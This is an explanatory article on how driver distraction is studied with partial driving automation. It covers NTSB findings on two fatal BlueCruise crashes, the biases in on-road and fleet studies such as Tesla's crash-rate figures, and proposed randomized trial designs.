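Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved Ford Mach-Es using BlueCruise. In one, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E traveling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda stopped in the center lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Mach-E's driver nor its systems braked or steered. The NTSB concluded that the navigation display had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on the automation.

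The Ford's monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. He repeatedly looked at the center screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. None of his glances away from the road lasted longer than two seconds, so a study that counted only long single glances would have missed them all. The 100-Car study used total time looking away, which here was at least 4.6 of the five seconds.

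The monitoring system made a similar mistake. It gave a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. It had warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, yet classified him as attentive throughout the last five seconds. Gershon calls such glances "check behaviors" in MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). They can satisfy the monitoring system without fully returning the driver's attention to the road.

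In Philadelphia, a Mach-E traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stationary car, which then struck the car in front of it. Two people died. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, cannabis may have worsened her impairment, and she was probably using her phone. The car's monitoring system could not always distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in front of the road, so its automatic glance data could have counted her phone use as attention.

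In both BlueCruise crashes, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford had just managed to steer around the stopped vehicle, though in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive Ford driver would therefore have had a chance of avoiding the collision, though it would have been difficult.

Distraction played a part in all three crashes, but that doesn't show how much distraction raises crash risk. Klauer and colleagues could calculate an odds ratio because they had thousands of clips of ordinary driving to compare with the crashes. The NTSB has no clips of other BlueCruise drivers who looked at the screen in the same way and arrived safely. The agency is also more likely to investigate a crash that raises questions about automation than a routine collision.

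There is also no complete count of crashes to divide by the miles driven. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation, but manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete and that manufacturers differ in how they find and report crashes, so a company can look more dangerous than another because it learns of more of its crashes.

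## What can on-road and fleet studies not show?

Recordings of everyday driving have gaps, just as crash reports do. Some gaps only make the results less certain, and recording more drivers or more hours would help. Others bias the results in one direction, and a larger study would make the estimates more precise without removing that bias.

### A few drivers and a few minutes

In the Volvo trial, group C drove for 8.2 hours with ACC in the last two weeks and was hands-free for 0.3 percent of that time, or about 90 seconds. The driver who sometimes steered with a leg accounted for 87 percent of the hands-free time, or almost 80 seconds.

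The trial's least certain estimate, the 6.57-fold rise in group A's odds of manipulating a phone with Pilot Assist on, also depends on very little driving. Reagan and colleagues report that phone manipulation took up 1.3 percent of 1.6 hours in the first half and 6.3 percent of 1.0 hour in the second. Spells averaged over half a minute, so there were about two in the first half and seven in the second. The confidence interval, from 0.04 to 1,065, includes both a steep fall and an enormous rise, so the estimate is almost useless by itself.

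A driver who contributes much of the data can bias a result in either direction, depending on that person's habits. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving drivers similar weight or by comparing rates instead of counts. For the Virginia owners, Dunn and colleagues planned to take the same number of clips from each driver, regardless of how much they drove. The five newest owners had 37 of the group's 159 crashes and near-crashes, but they also drove more than the others, and their rate per minute of driving was no higher than the group's.

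Morando and colleagues used a third remedy in their Bayesian model of glances. It estimates each driver's typical glance as a compromise between that driver's own data and the group average. In a simple version, the weight on the driver's own data is

*n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of glances recorded and *k* is the variance among one driver's glances divided by the variance between drivers. The published values for manual driving give a *k* of about 21. A driver with five glances therefore gets a weight of 19 percent, and one with 200 gets 91 percent. This stops a handful of odd glances from making someone look extreme. But it can't make up for missing comparisons, and only two of the study's 16 drivers appeared in both the manual and the assisted data.

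### Missing video

In the Model 3 study, coders often couldn't see where the driver was looking, for instance because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. The more serious the event, the more often this happened:

| Type of event | Events | No usable glance data | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders | 3,786 | 1,229 | 32% |
| Escalated reminders, including lockouts | 72 | 42 | 58% |
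| Lockouts | 16 | 11 | 69% |

Hand data were also missing more often for escalated reminders (36 percent) than for first-stage ones (19 percent), and sunglasses can't explain that difference because they don't hide a driver's hands. Reminders may therefore have escalated more often at night, when drivers are more likely to be tired. If so, the usable video makes drivers look more attentive than they were. But drivers in the Swedish recordings looked at the road center more at night than by day, so leaving out ordinary night driving could make drivers look less attentive than they were.

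Mueller and colleagues found similar patterns when they included events with partly missing data, but including those events can't recover glances that nobody could see. Assuming different behavior in the missing events shows how much they could change the result. In the usable video, drivers looked off-road for 11 percent of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder. If they looked away twice as much in the missing third of events, the true figure would be about 15 percent. It would be 7 percent if they never looked away in the missing events and 40 percent if they always did.

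Eye trackers can fill some of the gaps. Mueller and colleagues considered them impractical for a field study like theirs, but the Swedish and Mercedes studies used them in everyday driving. The Swedish team still had too little night driving to analyze. In Virginia, glare on the instrument panel sometimes hid the automation's icons, so the researchers had to leave out those parts of the trip.

Even perfect video would not show that a driver was lost in thought. Dunn and colleagues counted only visible signs of mental distraction, such as talking to a passenger. If automation encourages mind-wandering, studies that rely on cameras will underestimate automation's effect on attention.

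### One screen for speed and music

The Model 3 shows Autopilot's status and the driver's music on the same screen, and the coders couldn't tell which one a driver was looking at. Mueller and colleagues therefore counted all use of the screen as driving-related, even if the driver was scrolling through playlists. This makes drivers seem less distracted than they are.

For glances, the researchers kept the screen separate from both the road and off-road areas. Counting it as off-road, as many other studies do, changes the result considerably:

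| Share of time looking off-road | Before a first-stage reminder | During the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Screen counted separately | 11% | 12% |
| Screen counted as off-road | 23% | 44% |

The reminder hardly affects off-road time under the first definition, but off-road time nearly doubles under the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing how long drivers looked at each area, so that others can regroup the data.

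It is hard to tell whether a driver who glances at the screen is supervising the automation. Ebel and colleagues partly solved this problem by linking glances to what the driver touched. A glance made while searching through a list is probably not supervision. But this method leaves out drivers who read the screen without touching it, and a driver who touches the map may be looking for the next exit.

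### Who volunteers, and how they behave on camera

Volunteers differ from other drivers, partly because researchers screen them. The Virginia borrowers were all between 25 and 54 and owned smartphones. The researchers turned away anyone who had more than two driving convictions or had caused an injury crash in the past three years. All 29 people in the Volvo trial had at least some college education, and 17 had done graduate work. Screening out people with several driving convictions probably makes the drivers studied look safer than average. Critics of the 2019 MIT paper pointed out that brand loyalty may have the same effect.

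Weighting can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used recordings of about 3,500 American drivers from 2012 to 2014. People aged 16 to 24 made up 37 percent of that sample but only 12 percent of licensed drivers, so Goodall counted each of them as about a third of a driver. None of the Virginia borrowers were under 25, so weighting can't show how people in that age group would have behaved.

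Researchers also tend to lend people fairly new cars and explain the automation first, while someone who buys a used car may get no explanation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) compared buyers of new and used cars in a survey of 3,466 people. New-car buyers said they understood both ACC and lane centering better, but they did no better when tested on their knowledge. The two groups also reported using the systems about equally often. Leaving out used-car buyers may therefore matter less than expected, though a survey can't show how those buyers watch the road.

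Drivers who know they are being filmed are likely to behave better whether the automation is on or off. If the effect is the same size in both conditions, it mostly cancels out when researchers compare them. It is a bigger problem for studies of change over time, because volunteers who gradually forget the cameras will look more and more distracted even if their trust in the car stays the same. Checking for the same trend in manual driving helps, because the cameras record that too.

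Being recorded doesn't stop every driver from misbehaving, as the driver with 12 lockouts showed. Drivers may forget built-in sensors more easily than added cameras. The eye tracker in the Mercedes cars, for example, was part of the production car and couldn't save video.

### A new car, new software and only one month

People who borrow a car have to get used to the car and the automation at the same time. The share of time that Model 3 drivers spent looking at the screen around first-stage reminders fell by 8 percentage points over the month. They may have been supervising Autopilot less, or they may have learned where to find the speed. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two explanations.

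Recording manual driving in the same car helps separate the effect of automation from the effect of an unfamiliar car, if unfamiliarity affects manual and assisted driving equally. It would be better to lend people the car with the automation disabled for the first few weeks and then turn it on.

A one-month trial could underestimate distraction in long-term use if drivers are still becoming more relaxed when they return the car, or overestimate it if they were distracted only because they were trying out a new system. In Utah, researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety repeated the same road test after drivers had commuted with the system for several weeks. This makes the start and end of a trial easier to compare, but doesn't show what drivers do in their second year.

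Software updates are harder to plan for. The Model 3s ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the study, and the researchers didn't examine whether updates affected behavior. The versions span more than a year, so drivers probably received them at different points in their month in the study. If so, the updates are more likely to have caused differences between drivers than a steady trend from week 1 to week 4. In the Volvo trial, the software was updated between groups, so the updates could explain differences between the groups.

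Researchers can at least record which software version each car is running. If some cars get an update weeks before others, they can also compare the two sets of drivers during those weeks.

### Drivers choose when to switch it on

People use automation mostly on easy roads. In this invented example, it has no effect at all on where drivers look:

| | Automation on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
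| Quiet highways | 90 hours, 20% of time looking away | 30 hours, 20% of time looking away |
| City streets | 10 hours, 10% of time looking away | 70 hours, 10% of time looking away |
| All roads | 19% of time looking away | 13% of time looking away |

A study that ignored road type would find that drivers look away almost 50% more with the automation on, but it would find no difference if it compared only highway driving with the automation on and off.

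Drivers use automation mostly on highways, which makes it look better in crash comparisons because highways have fewer crashes per mile. Tesla used to publish quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes. From mid-2018 to early 2021, these figures implied that the crash rate with Autopilot on was 43 percent lower than in Teslas driven with only their active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

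Goodall worked out how much of this difference came from the roads. In MIT's Tesla recordings, about 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of other miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In the recordings of 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile on other roads as on freeways. If the freeway rate is 1 and Autopilot has no effect, the expected crash rates are

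with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The choice of roads alone would make the crash rate with Autopilot 37 percent lower than the rate without it. After Goodall adjusted for road type, the difference shrank from 43 percent to 10 percent, and Autopilot had the higher rate in two of the eleven quarters.

Even the remaining 10 percent may not be due to Autopilot. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave the highway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla counted a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system had switched off less than five seconds before impact, but these maneuvers take longer than that. Drivers may also use Autopilot less in rain or snow.

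Adjusting for roads and weather can't account for drivers who switch the automation on because they plan to use their phones. Researchers can reliably solve this problem only by deciding when the automation is available.

### Fleet logs

Data from a manufacturer's fleet can cover millions of miles, so chance affects the results much less. But the logs often don't record where the driver was looking. The Mercedes logs include eye-tracking data, but privacy rules kept Ebel and colleagues from telling individual drivers apart. They could compare trips with and without automation, but couldn't follow one driver over repeated trips. Giving each driver a random code would allow this without revealing names, if the car could identify the driver.

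The manufacturer also decides what to count and what to release. Tesla published only the average distance between crashes, not the number of crashes or miles, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval for the 10 percent difference. In January 2022, Tesla revised its past reports so that they no longer separated cars driven with active safety features from cars driven without them, and some older crash rates changed slightly (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*).

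Government data can have a similar gap. According to Streetsblog's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022), Teslas were involved in 273, or about 70 percent, of the driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first count. The agency said it didn't know what share of the equipped cars were Teslas or how far people drove them. If Teslas covered 70 percent of the miles driven with such systems, their crash rate was the same as that of the other makes combined. If they covered 35 percent, their rate was more than four times as high.

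Better baselines would help. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at the driverless-car company Waymo, calculated crash rates for ordinary traffic in several US urban areas, with separate figures for freeways and surface streets. Their aim was to evaluate driverless cars, but researchers could use the same approach for partial automation if manufacturers released crash and mileage data by road type.

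### Who pays, and who can check the results

Many funders of this research have a stake in the results. Carmakers, suppliers and insurers fund MIT's recordings. IIHS, which insurers fund, also supported the Volvo and Model 3 analyses. NHTSA paid for Russell and colleagues' study of lent cars. The AAA Foundation, a charity funded by motor clubs and insurers, paid Virginia Tech to reanalyze the data from the lent cars together with data from the owners' cars. The Swedish work had public funding, but one of its three authors worked for Volvo Cars. One author of the Mercedes study worked for MBition, a Mercedes-Benz software company.

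Industry involvement doesn't predict the findings in any simple way. The Mercedes study found a large increase in long glances with automation on, while the Swedish study found little change. A stronger reason for concern is that outsiders can seldom recheck the coding, in MIT's studies or in others, because recordings of drivers' faces and daily routes are too private to post online.

Some researchers have shared part of their work. Morando and colleagues published thousands of sets of values drawn from their fitted model, which others can use to simulate glances without seeing any video. Goodall put the data for the Tesla analysis in a public repository. Frame-by-frame labels of where drivers looked, without the video, would be even more useful because other researchers could apply their own definition of an off-road glance. A few independent coders would still need access to the video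 to check the labels.

### Designs that would do better

To study how habits develop, researchers should record drivers from when they first get a car, new or used, and continue for several years. Most existing studies miss either the first weeks or everything after the first month. Some drivers would sell their cars or tire of taking part during a long study, so researchers would need to check whether those who leave differ from those who stay.

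To measure the effect of automation, researchers could make it available on randomly chosen days and compare each driver's total phone use on days with and without it. The Utah study came close by having drivers leave the automation off one day a week. Choosing the days at random would prevent drivers from saving their manual day for a trip on which they wouldn't have used the automation anyway.

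Attention reminders are even easier to randomize, because a carmaker can change their timing with a software update. Half of the owners who agree to take part could keep the current settings, and the other half could get earlier reminders that escalate faster, as Mueller and colleagues propose. Each driver should keep the same settings throughout, since habits learned with one version could carry over to the other. To compare the versions, researchers would have to measure glances directly rather than count reminders, because stricter settings produce more reminders even if drivers behave the same way.

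A trial like this could detect changes in glances with a fairly small number of cars, but detecting a change in crashes would take far more. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction, each group would need about 1,400 crashes. At the average rate Tesla reported for Autopilot, about 28 crashes per 100 million miles, each group would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles. A million cars per group would cover that distance in a year if each drove 5,000 miles with the automation on. Only large manufacturers have access to so many cars, so outside researchers would need to agree on the analysis with them in advance and receive the crash and mileage counts for both groups.
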